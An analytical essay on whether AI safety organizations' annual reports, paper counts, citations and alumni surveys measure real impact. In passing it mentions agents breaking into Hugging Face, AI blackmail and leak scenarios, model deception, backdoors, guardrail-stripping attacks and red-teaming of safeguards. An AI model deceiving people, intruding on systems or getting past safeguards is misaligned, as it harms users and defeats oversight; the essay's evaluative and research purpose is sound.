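# What AI safety organizations' annual reports count, and whether it measures impact

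## What do AI safety organizations count in their annual reports?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including catastrophes. Most of its organizations are small nonprofits and research institutes. Some do research, and many also do field-building, which aims to increase the number, skill or resources of the people working on AI safety. They run courses and fellowships, give researchers computing time, and hold events where newcomers can meet people already in the field.

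Several of these groups publish annual reports, and much of their content is numbers. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit best known for a one-sentence public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, sent its newsletter readers a Year in Review in December 2023 and another a year later (Center for AI Safety, 2023, 2024). Both reviews divide the Center's work into research, advocacy and field-building. The Center's *Field Building* page describes the aim of field-building as supporting existing researchers, lowering the barriers for new ones and expanding the community.

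Organizations publish counts partly to raise money. Both of the Center's reviews close with a request for donations. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research institute in London, thanks its large funders by name in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which also gives the year's spending ($11.9 million) and links for new donors. Grants from big funders can be large. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that trains people to enter the field, announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

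Counts also help with hiring. Kairos used the same announcement to advertise ten jobs. In a September 2026 job advert, it introduced itself as having trained more than 1,200 people, up from over 600 in a hiring post a year earlier. This gives the people who write these reports a reason to choose numbers that grow, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### Outputs, outcomes and impact

Suppose a doctoral student wants to test whether she can detect a hidden backdoor in a large language model, but her university has no computer powerful enough. The Center for AI Safety runs a compute cluster, a shared set of specialized processors on which researchers run and train AI models. According to the Center's *Compute Cluster* page, the cluster has 256 A100 chips, is free for safety researchers and comes with a support team. The Center gives the student an account, and some months later she publishes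 a paper.

The account and the paper are outputs, which are things a program directly delivers and can count. An outcome is a later change in the people or research the program reached, for example if the student drops her old topic and makes a career of backdoor detection.

Impact is much harder to measure. It is the part of a change in AI risk that would not have happened without the program. Suppose AI companies adopt the student's method and release fewer models with backdoors. If another group was about to publish the same method, most of that improvement would have happened anyway, and the cluster's impact is only the remainder.

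The subtraction requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the program had not existed. Without the cluster, the student might have rented processors from a cloud company, settled for a smaller model, or given up. Nobody can observe which, so evaluators usually estimate the counterfactual from the results of a comparison group, made up of similar people who did not take part. Here, that could be researchers who applied for computing time and narrowly missed getting it.

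Annual reports count each user as one, but the effect of an account also depends on who gets it. By September 2025 the Center was taking new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Someone who already holds a safety grant would probably have done some safety research anyway, so giving them an account may change less than giving one to a student with no other access. But it may change more if the grant holders are much better researchers.

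### The Center's 2023 and 2024 reviews

These are the main field-building counts from the two reviews.

| What the Center counted | 2023 | 2024 | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using the cluster | about 200 "users" onboarded | around 350 "researchers" supported | Doubtful |
| Cluster projects | 63 | no figure | No |
| Papers from the cluster | 32 | 77 new, 109 in total | Yes |
| Citations of those papers | no figure | over 4,000 | No |
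| Philosophy fellowship | a dozen fellows, 21 papers | no figure | No |
| Course participants | about 100, in two cohorts | 240, in a different course | No |
| Conference socials | roughly 300 people at each of two | over 200 across two | Roughly |
| Benchmark competition | no figure | 120 registrants | No |
| Newsletter subscribers | over 7,500, two newsletters | over 24,000, one newsletter | Roughly |

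Only the paper counts are consistent from one review to the next. The 32 papers in the first review and the 77 new ones in the second add up to 109, the lifetime total the Center reported in 2024, so it seems to have kept one running list and counted no paper twice.

Production clearly rose, though the jump from 32 to 77 papers overstates the increase somewhat. The cluster opened in February 2023 and the first count ended that November, so the 32 papers cover about nine months and the 77 cover roughly the next thirteen. The rate rose from between three and four papers a month to about six. Papers also appear some time after the research starts, so a new cluster will almost always have a low first count, and some of the 2024 papers must have come from work begun in 2023.

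The figures for people are less clear. In 2023 the Center counted users it had "onboarded", which presumably means people with accounts. A year later it counted 350 researchers the cluster had "supported", which could mean the same thing or could include co-authors who never logged in. The period is also unclear. The 350 appears in the same sentence as the lifetime total for papers, so it seems to be a lifetime figure too. If it is, and if the two words mean the same thing, the cluster gained about 150 people in 2024, fewer than in its first ten months. If instead all 350 used the cluster during 2024, use grew by three quarters.

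The course figures for 2023 and 2024 do not form a single trend, because they count people who took different courses. About a hundred people in 2023 took Introduction to ML Safety, a technical program on machine learning that offers discussion groups, mentorship and a small stipend. The 240 in 2024 took a new, non-technical course for a wider public, built on the Center's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*.

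The Center's 2023 subscriber figure covers two newsletters and its 2024 figure only one, but this barely affects the comparison. The Center said that the one newsletter tripled its subscribers during 2024, so it had about 8,000 at the start of the year, close to the 2023 figure.

A count can also depend on when it was made. The 2023 review credits the philosophy fellows, academic philosophers who spent seven months on AI safety, with 21 research papers. The Center for AI Safety's *Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page puts the number at 18 "thus far", all "soon to be published". The two figures are consistent if the page is older, but the page shows that the Center counted papers its fellows had written, whether or not they had been published.

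This fellowship is a rare case where some information about cost is also public. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000, which Open Philanthropy had recommended. We can't work out a cost per paper or per fellow from this grant, because it also paid for a workshop on a different subject and for competition prizes. The fellows also produced other work besides the 21 papers, and the Center lists three conference workshops, two books and a special issue of a journal.

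The Center may also count some papers in two categories. The projects it credits to its cluster include an automated attack on chatbots' safety guardrails and two sets of tests for AI models, MACHIAVELLI and DecodingTrust. The 2023 review presents all three under research, as the Center's own work. If the 32 cluster papers include these three, the Center counts them both as research and as support for the field. The Center does not state in either review how much of a paper's computing has to come from the cluster for the paper to count.

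Three omissions matter more than these minor problems. Neither review gives the running cost of the cluster, so a donor cannot compare it with the obvious alternative of giving researchers money to rent processors. Neither gives a completion rate for the courses, so "240 participants" could mean 240 people who finished or 240 who came to the first session. Neither has a comparison group; the closest substitute is a survey in which the Center asked users how much their projects depended on the cluster.

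Both reviews are newsletters to supporters, and the Center describes their contents as highlights, so it isn't reasonable to expect an evaluation. An activity missing from a review may have gone badly, or may just have been less interesting to readers.

The Center for AI Safety has not extended the series with a review of 2025. In June 2026, its website menu listed Impact Reports for 2023 and 2024 but none for 2025. The archive of its *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026), which carried both Years in Review, contains no third up to the issue of November 24.

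### GovAI, BlueDot Impact and Kairos

Other organizations have newer numbers, most of them counts of people. GovAI's main training program is a fellowship in which people spend three months full-time on a supervised research project. In the opening note of the annual report, the director puts the number of fellows in 2025 at 74. The figure in the chapter on talent is 81, and GovAI does not explain the difference. The 81 fits the rest of the report better, because GovAI expects around 100 fellows in 2026 and calls that an increase of nearly 25%. An increase to 100 would be about 23% from 81, but 35% from 74. The gap is small, but a few dozen people on a full-time program are about the easiest thing in the field to count.

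GovAI also reports fifteen research scholars, who stay for a year, and sixteen people who completed a part-time, twelve-week policy course. Counting people who finished is unusual, but GovAI does not say how many started, so readers can't calculate a completion rate here either.

BlueDot Impact, which began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, listed "10,000+" under the heading "People trained" on its *About us* page in November 2026. Further down the page, BlueDot explains that over 10,000 people have taken its free online courses. The courses cover biosecurity as well as AI safety and AI governance, so some of these people trained for a different field. The total is cumulative. BlueDot reports 400 participants for its first course in 2022, 900 people for 2023 and 3,500 for 2024. If those are separate yearly intakes, more than half of the total came in 2025 and 2026. BlueDot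 does not say how many people completed a course.

Kairos runs the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs beginners with experienced researchers. In its September 2026 announcement, Kairos expected to accept "well over 500 mentees" in the current round. This is a forecast for one round, whereas GovAI's figure covers a whole year. A mentee is also a much smaller unit than a fellow. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* site, mentees work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months, and many have never done research before.

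| Organization | Latest count | Period | What one person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 74 or 81 fellows | 2025 | Three months of full-time supervised research |
| BlueDot Impact | over 10,000 people trained | All years to November 2026 | Took a free online course, in some cases on biosecurity |
| Kairos, SPAR only | well over 500 mentees expected | One round in 2026 | Three months of remote research, 5 to 20 hours a week |
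| Kairos, main programs together | over 1,200 people trained | Just over two years to September 2026 | Took part in SPAR or another of its main programs |

Raw headcounts are a poor basis for comparing these programs. If full-time means 40 hours a week, a SPAR mentee works between an eighth and a half of the hours of a GovAI fellow, so 500 mentees are equivalent to about 60 to 250 full-time fellows. GovAI's 81 fellows fall within that range, although SPAR's headcount is six times as large. Hours are also a crude measure, because they leave out the quality of the supervision and how able the participants were to begin with.

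These counts can grow for reasons outside the program. Kairos received 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round, up from 2,400 six months before. It reports that many applicants said they were drawn in by recent events, including the release of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It also says that many more of the applications now seem weak, though the number of strong ones has risen too. GovAI's applications also rose, from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. Better programs and advertising may explain some of the growth at the two organizations, but some of it would have happened even if neither had changed anything.

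Adding up the organizations' counts of people trained would not give the size of the field, because the programs suit people at different stages and one person can go through several. Someone might take a BlueDot course, then do a SPAR project, then a GovAI fellowship. All three organizations would correctly count that person, so the total would include them three times.

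## Do papers and citations show that research made AI safer?

Papers are easier to count than people, since each one has a title, a date and a list of authors. They are also a long way from a reduction in risk. Before a paper from the Center for AI Safety's compute cluster adds to the cluster's impact, all of these have to be true:

1. The researchers needed the cluster to write it.
2. It concerns a serious risk.
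3. Its result is sound.
4. Someone uses the result.
5. Risk falls because they use it.

The cluster's total of 109 papers is a poor guide to their effect. If, hypothetically, half of the remaining papers dropped out at each of the five steps, about three would be left at the end. A single excellent paper could also matter more than the other 108.

### Did the researchers need the cluster?

The main evidence is a user survey that the Center for AI Safety described in its 2023 review. Of the labs that responded, 70% said their project would not have been possible in its current scope without the cluster. The other 30% said the cluster significantly accelerated their research.

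The Center doesn't say how many labs it asked or how many answered. Ten replies could produce exactly 70% and 30%. The cluster had about 200 users at the time, and if only a few of them replied, they were probably the ones who had gained most from it. They were also rating a free service that they presumably wanted to keep. The result is suspiciously good, because no lab said that the cluster had made little difference (the two percentages add up to 100).

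Because the statement includes the phrase "in its current scope", a lab that would otherwise have run the same experiment on a smaller model could also honestly agree with it, even though most of its paper would have existed anyway. The labs that only worked faster would probably still have written their papers, but later. Both kinds of paper count in full toward the cluster's total.

Large experiments are expensive, so the cluster was probably essential for some of these papers, but we can't tell from the survey how many. The Center could get better evidence cheaply by asking applicants what they would do if it turned them down, or by comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones.

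### Do the papers concern a serious risk?

The Center for AI Safety's website lists many of the cluster's papers, on a wide range of topics. One describes a lie detector for language models that asks unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. Another found that a model trained on a fact in one direction ("A is B") does not automatically learn the reverse. Others describe a machine-learning method for detecting Android malware and a dataset of source code with security flaws.

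The lie detector has an obvious connection to catastrophic risk, because people need to know when a powerful AI system is deceiving them. The malware detector uses AI to protect phones, which is useful but doesn't make AI safer. There is a case for including it, since AI also helps attackers and better defenses would limit the damage. The Center screens for relevance. Its cluster is for work on the safety of machine learning systems, and researchers on other topics have to justify the link. But every paper included in the count has equal weight.

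### The *Safetywashing* study

The Center's own researchers have shown why a safety label isn't enough. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI models.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. If B is the table of standardized scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores.

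Next they flipped the scale of each safety benchmark where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and checked how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
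|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyped bias | 28.5% |
| HarmBench, with human-written attacks | Resists attempts to get harmful output | −31.4% |
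| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. ETHICS scores correlate about as strongly with general ability. Overall, Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track general ability and the computing power spent on training.

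If a safety score goes up whenever a company trains a bigger model, it would have gone up without any safety research. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety. A negative correlation between a safety score and model capability means the problem gets worse as models improve, so it is less likely to go away by itself.

Even when a benchmark correlates highly with capability across models, a paper that uses it can still have value, because a team could make one fixed model more truthful without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, a measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It can be a fair way to compare techniques on a single model, but across models it mostly tracks accuracy. They argue, however, that people ignore such limits once a benchmark becomes popular. They give the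 example of Google DeepMind, which reported results on one part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included that part only as a contrast. The study is therefore stronger evidence against companies' claims about new models than against any particular cluster paper.

Later work suggests that the link between safety and ability varies a lot with the test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on safety benchmarks for AI agents, models that act through software tools. The same 18 models ranked in different orders on three of the benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but last at recognizing harmless behavior on R-Judge, where models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe,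 which may make a weak model look safer than it is.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of +60%) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44%). The second correlation weakened to −16% when they widened the group to 40 models, though the data are too noisy to show whether that change is real. On long computer tasks, by contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026) links better instruction-following with safer behavior, though not with reliably safe behavior. A better "safety score" in a paper could mean any of these things.

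### Are the results sound?

Wang and colleagues nearly published a false finding themselves, and it would have counted as one paper. Among their first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognizing harmless behavior on R-Judge (a correlation of −64%). With 18 models, the correlation disappeared (+2%). When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

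They also found a problem with R-Judge's main score, F1, which combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its "unsafe" labels are right. If a share p of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2p/(1+p). On R-Judge, p is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, all of which can at least partly tell safe from unsafe. Statisticians already knew that F1 behaves this way.

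Peer review catches some errors of this kind, but the Center does not say how many of the 109 papers passed it.

### Citations and adoption

The Center for AI Safety reported over 4,000 citations for the cluster's papers by the end of 2024, or about 37 per paper. That average could come from a few famous papers and many that hardly anyone cites. A citation shows that other researchers noticed a paper, but not that they used it or thought it was right. Critical citations also count the same as favorable ones. Wang and colleagues cite R-Judge and then explain what is wrong with its headline score. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, cite HarmBench partly to criticize it for reporting one attack success rate across very different kinds of harm.

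Records of adoption are better evidence. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests and a standard method for testing whether attacks can get a model to comply. According to the Center, the American and British AI Safety Institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models, relied on it when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institutes' technical report on their joint test of the upgraded version of that model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) has an appendix on how the American institute tested the model's safeguards. Researchers also still use HarmBench. For example, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) draws on results from 77 models.

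However, the Center presents HarmBench as its own research, not as an achievement of the cluster. The cluster's paper list has an entry with the same twelve authors, so the project may well have used the cluster too. Even then, it would be one paper, written largely by the Center's own staff, and it wouldn't show whether anyone had adopted the work of outside users.

For those users the Center offers little beyond citations. One exception is a paper showing that a few hundred dollars was enough to remove nearly all the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 model. The Center notes that the paper came up in the US Congress, during the AI Insight Forum. This mention shows that policymakers heard about the result, which a citation wouldn't show, but the Center doesn't report that anyone changed a rule because of it.

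### Did risk fall?

Even a widely used benchmark helps only if someone acts on the results. If a company fixes a weakness that a test revealed, we still need to estimate how much harm the weakness would otherwise have caused.

Benchmark scores are a weak basis for that estimate. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how bad each failure is. They point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm users experience. When they combined failure rates with estimates of how often the relevant situations come up in real use, the implied risk of systems with similar scores could differ about tenfold.

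The British institute also measures safeguards more directly, by having experts attack them. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the expert effort needed to get past safeguards against certain malicious requests differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. The 40-fold difference is evidence that some safeguards have improved, but published research, the companies' private work or more spending could each be responsible.

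Some papers may even raise risk for a while, because attackers as well as defenders can learn from a paper on removing a model's safeguards. The usual defense of publishing such work is that companies can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. That is reasonable, but it means the benefit depends on whether companies then fix them.

The Center for AI Safety has since started to track risk separately from ability. *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* introduced the Center's dashboard, which has a risk index alongside text and vision rankings. The index averages six tests of dangerous behavior. Different safety tests can rank models differently, so the index's ranking depends on which six the Center picked. The index also can't show which research made a model safer.

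### The case for counting papers

Paper counts take almost no work to compile, and outsiders can check them. The Center, for example, links to a Google Scholar page of papers that the cluster supported. Counts are available within a year, while an effect on risk may take much longer to appear. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, defends publication on similar grounds, arguing that a paper's true impact often becomes clear only after years and that institutions need an earlier sign of quality when they hand out jobs, grants and computing time.

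If the cluster had run for two years without producing a paper, that would be strong evidence that it had done little for AI safety.

This is a good argument for using the count as a minimum test, but not for trying to maximize it. If funding depends on the number of papers, programs have a reason to favor short, easy projects over a two-year attempt at a hard problem that may fail, and researchers have a reason to split one study into three. Researchers may also relabel their work as safety research. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of this "safetywashing", and free processors reserved for safety research give researchers the same reason to relabel.

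AI has made these incentives worse by making papers easier to produce. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *Explaining the New Policies* that authors can now solve important open problems without understanding them. For 2027 it limited each author to five submissions and required a video explaining the work. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the public list shows 1,665.

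Machine learning has the same problem on a larger scale. ICLR now allows at most 20 papers per author, and only one from a team in which nobody is qualified to review. About 20% of its 2026 submissions came from such teams. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. It also says many of the submissions from these teams were excellent.

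In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) observes that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences. A rising paper count may therefore reflect better AI tools more than the effect of a field-building program. This probably explains little of the cluster's growth, because the Center's figures stop in December 2024, but it would matter a great deal for a count made now. STOC's committee puts ICLR submissions at 12,000 for 2025 and 60,000 for 2027, so a program whose submissions tripled over that period would have grown more slowly than the conference.

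## Do participants' later careers show that a program worked?

If a training program works, some of its participants should later do useful safety work they would not have done otherwise. Many programs therefore report jobs as well as attendance. MATS, which pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors for about three months, decided after its summer 2023 round that end-of-program ratings weren't enough and it needed to follow people's careers for another 3 to 12 months.

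A job is an outcome, so it is closer to impact than a place on a course, but it doesn't by itself show that the program made a difference. If 80% of a program's alumni work in AI safety, many of them might have entered the field anyway, because the program admitted the applicants who looked most likely to succeed. If the figure comes from a survey, it may also be too high, because alumni who left the field may not have replied. Some surveys may ask alumni what they would have done without the program, but alumni can only guess.

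### The MATS alumni survey

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment, roughly the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That figure is made up of 49% with a job or internship and 29% doing independent research.

A 46% response rate means MATS asked about 157 people, and 85 of them did not answer. About 56 of those who did were working on alignment. The true share is therefore between 36% (56/157), if none of the other 85 were, and 90% (141/157), if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't tell from the survey where in that range the true share lies.

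MATS also corrected its figure for the share of respondents working on AI capabilities, meaning on making AI more powerful, which may increase risk. It first reported 7% (five people), but two of the five had not finished the program in the period the survey covered, and two more had replied after the cutoff for the statistics. That left one person, or 1.4%. Including the two late replies would make it 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argues that this would mislead because other alumni had also replied late. According to MATS, two of these three people worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of whom also worked on alignment, and the third was at a startup incubator working on ventures meant to help safety. MATS deserves credit for publishing these details, which show how much the results of a small survey depend on decisions about whom to count.

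The survey's evidence about the counterfactual is weaker. MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Only 68% of the 72 respondents had published any alignment research, so the 78% must refer to a smaller group. MATS also combines "possibly" and "probably", which are very different answers.

The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, considers this perhaps the most significant number in the survey. She argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That may be right, but people would also give up a stipend for a program that was extremely useful to them, so the number fits both explanations.

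MATS has since grown to 446 fellows, and it reports in its summer 2026 announcement that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. Another MATS announcement limits both percentages to people who graduated before 2025, which is sensible because recent graduates have had little time to find jobs. The new 80% figure includes security work, so its similarity to the old 78% doesn't show that the rate has stayed the same.

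### Placement figures from other programs

BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have reached over 10,000 people, advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". It doesn't define "impactful" or say how many graduates it tracked or how it tracked them. A full-time research job would presumably count, but it's unclear whether a volunteer position or a promotion at the person's existing employer would. BlueDot also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. If it counts grant holders as having landed a role, the 25% includes people whose work BlueDot itself funds.

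A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, but according to the same page, only "a few thousand people" are working to make AI go well. BlueDot's recent graduates are unlikely to make up so much of the field. Either the 25% applies to far fewer people than everyone who took a course, or "impactful" includes a lot of work outside AI safety (BlueDot also teaches biosecurity).

Kairos gives a number of people instead of a percentage. In what it calls a "shallow retrospective", it identified around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after its programs. This count doesn't show how many of them took those roles because of the programs.

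*Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, the largest collection of careers, draws on 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI's. Christopher Clay, who gathered the profiles, estimated that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, but calls this a rough result. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and the profiles came from people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who left the field have less reason to list the fellowship, so the true share is probably lower. Clay also estimated that about 30 people worked at leading AI companies outside the explicit safety teams, and a retention rate doesn't show whether their work raises or lowers risk.

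Clay's more solid finding is that 139 of the 647 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, so placement figures, like headcounts, can count one person several times. One alumnus described starting at AI Safety Camp while taking an introductory course, then attending two rounds of MATS.

### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks or months. Its organizers commissioned a consultancy, Arb Research, to estimate how many new researchers the camp had produced. Two of Arb's directors were alumni, though a colleague who was not an alumnus carried out the investigation.

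Besides using participants' own accounts, Arb looked up the publications of 101 people from three online camps. It found 21 who had published on AI after the camp but not before, excluding work from the camp project itself. It then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction.

Arb's survey gave a wider range. Four of 24 respondents, or 17%, called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the share is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb estimated the share at 5–10%, with 70% confidence, and divided the cost of a 100-person camp by the number of new researchers.

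| Cost of the camp | Share who become new researchers | Cost per new researcher |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 10% | $6,000 |
| $60,000 | 5% | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | $30,000 |
| $300,000 | 5% | $60,000 |

Arb's central range for the camp's cost per researcher was $12,000 to $30,000. By comparison, Arb found that one funder's grants for people learning AI safety skills averaged $53,000 a year. At the survey's lowest rate, 1.6%, the camp's cost per researcher would be roughly $37,000 to $187,000, so the camp looks cheap only if the 5–10% rate is about right.

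The count of eight people is the weak point, because people who apply to an AI safety camp are already interested in AI safety, and some would have published within a few years without it. Arb acknowledges this, but it had no similar group of non-participants to show how many, so the 7.9% could be well above the camp's real effect. Arb's report is still much more useful than a placement rate on a recruitment page, because it includes the method and the unflattering estimates.

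### An audit of 17 programs

Thomas-Walters examined how AI safety talent programs evaluate themselves, using AI to search for their claims and then checking every figure against the live page. The sample was MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, SPAR, Pathfinder, the Global Challenges Project, Kairos, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, Apart Research, the Talos Fellowship, Astra, Anthropic Fellows, MARS, ERA Cambridge and the Horizon Fellowship. It did not include GovAI, and its 17 cases are not fully independent because Kairos runs both SPAR and Pathfinder.

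| What a program has published | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, follow-up of rejected applicants, or randomization | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Some of the highest figures had the least published support. LASR Labs gave its figure of 90% of alumni working in AI safety or security only in recruitment posts, and Talos gave its 70% (58 of 83 people) only in a donation appeal. Neither had published an impact report. MATS and ARENA, which had, reported lower figures. Thomas-Walters also found that the organizations with the most money tended to share the fewest details.

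The zero in the first row seems correct. The closest counterexample in the comments came from ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and was not in the sample. It said the audit had prompted it to publish its own impact assessment, with a response rate, caveats and a full cost per outcome. It still had no comparison group, but it planned to have one for its next cohort. Thomas-Walters writes in the audit that every program that discusses the counterfactual asks participants to report it themselves. That statement needs qualifying, because Arb also used publication records.

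Comparison groups are normal in some other kinds of training. Generation's *Measuring What Counts* describes a study of the charity's job training in India. Within 90 days, 66% of its graduates had found work, compared with 21% of people from government programs for similar professions. Generation may have admitted more employable people, so its training may not explain the whole gap, but readers can at least compare the 66% with another figure.

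Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, suggested in a comment on the audit that AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programs had little reason to. He also said that Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker that funds many of these programs, had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the investigations. This is consistent with the audit, which covers only published evidence. Funders may therefore know more than the public does, but outsiders can't check whether those investigations used a comparison group.

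Kidd also questioned whether a conventional evaluator could assess these programs. The main benefit of AI safety work would be a lower risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe in the short run, and experts disagree about whether some well-known techniques help or harm. He would welcome independent analysis by a capable team, but thinks the necessary expertise is scarce. The audit says programs have not established whether their applicants got careers in AI safety, and finding that out requires much less expertise than judging the value of those careers.

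He also argues that MATS mainly exists to help people enter the field sooner, and does not need to be the only reason they enter it. That is a fair defense, since a good researcher starting a year early is worth something. Thomas-Walters answered that a study could test for this speedup by comparing how long participants and similar non-participants took to find their first role.

Surveys of participants also can't show whether a MATS graduate took a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, in which case the field has not grown. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek concludes that the field has strong pipelines for young technical researchers but too few senior people to mentor them. If so, one more junior applicant may add little. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, but asked about their needs and hiring difficulties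 in general. It would be more direct to ask employers, each time they hire a graduate, whom they would have hired instead. Employers could also report how much time a program's selection process saved them, a benefit that a placement rate doesn't measure.

### Asking people in the field what brought them there

Funders can also start with people in the field and ask which programs influenced them. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a member of its grantmaking staff, 60% named at least one program or organization that her team funded. University groups came first with 25%, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%. MATS got 2%, but it was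 new and small at the time.

This method has some advantages over alumni surveys. People did not choose from a list of programs, so they could also name a partner or a book, and many named particular writers. The method also lets a funder compare programs that might all claim credit for the same career.

The essay acknowledges that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organizations, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had that funder's grantees in mind. It also notes that the results mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. I would add another bias, which better recruitment couldn't fix. The survey includes people who entered or seemed likely to enter the field, but not those who attended the same events and lost interest. If a university group had influenced ten respondents, we could not tell from the survey whether it had reached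 twenty students or two thousand.

The essay's case studies show how a program might matter. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, says it "definitely wouldn't exist" without MATS, where he developed his research agenda and found early colleagues. But he also credits personal grants, encouragement from people in the San Francisco area, and the donors who provided starting capital. Each of these may have been necessary, in which case every funder involved could truthfully say that Apollo depended on its money. The author says she cherry-picked the cases to some extent, so they can't be used to estimate how often programs matter in this way.

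### Comparing participants with people who were turned down

The cheapest improvement would be to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. Many programs already have the data they need, and Thomas-Walters suggests measuring who works full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision. A program would:

1. Publish its definition of success before looking at any results.
2. List the lowest-ranked people it admitted and the highest-ranked people it rejected.
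3. Look up both groups' jobs and publications in public sources, ideally using someone who doesn't know who got in.
4. Compare the shares who succeeded.

The comparison doesn't depend on a survey, so missing replies are less of a problem. It is still biased slightly in the program's favor, because the people the program admitted had higher scores.

A regression discontinuity design is meant to remove that advantage. The evaluator plots success against application score and fits one line to the people above the admission cutoff and another to those below it. Both lines will usually slope upward, because better applicants do better with or without the program. If the program helps, there should also be a jump at the cutoff, the size of which is the estimated effect. The method assumes that people just above and just below the cutoff are otherwise alike. There is some evidence that scores are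 noisy enough for this assumption to hold. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior ones, the average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest performers had initially been rated "below average".

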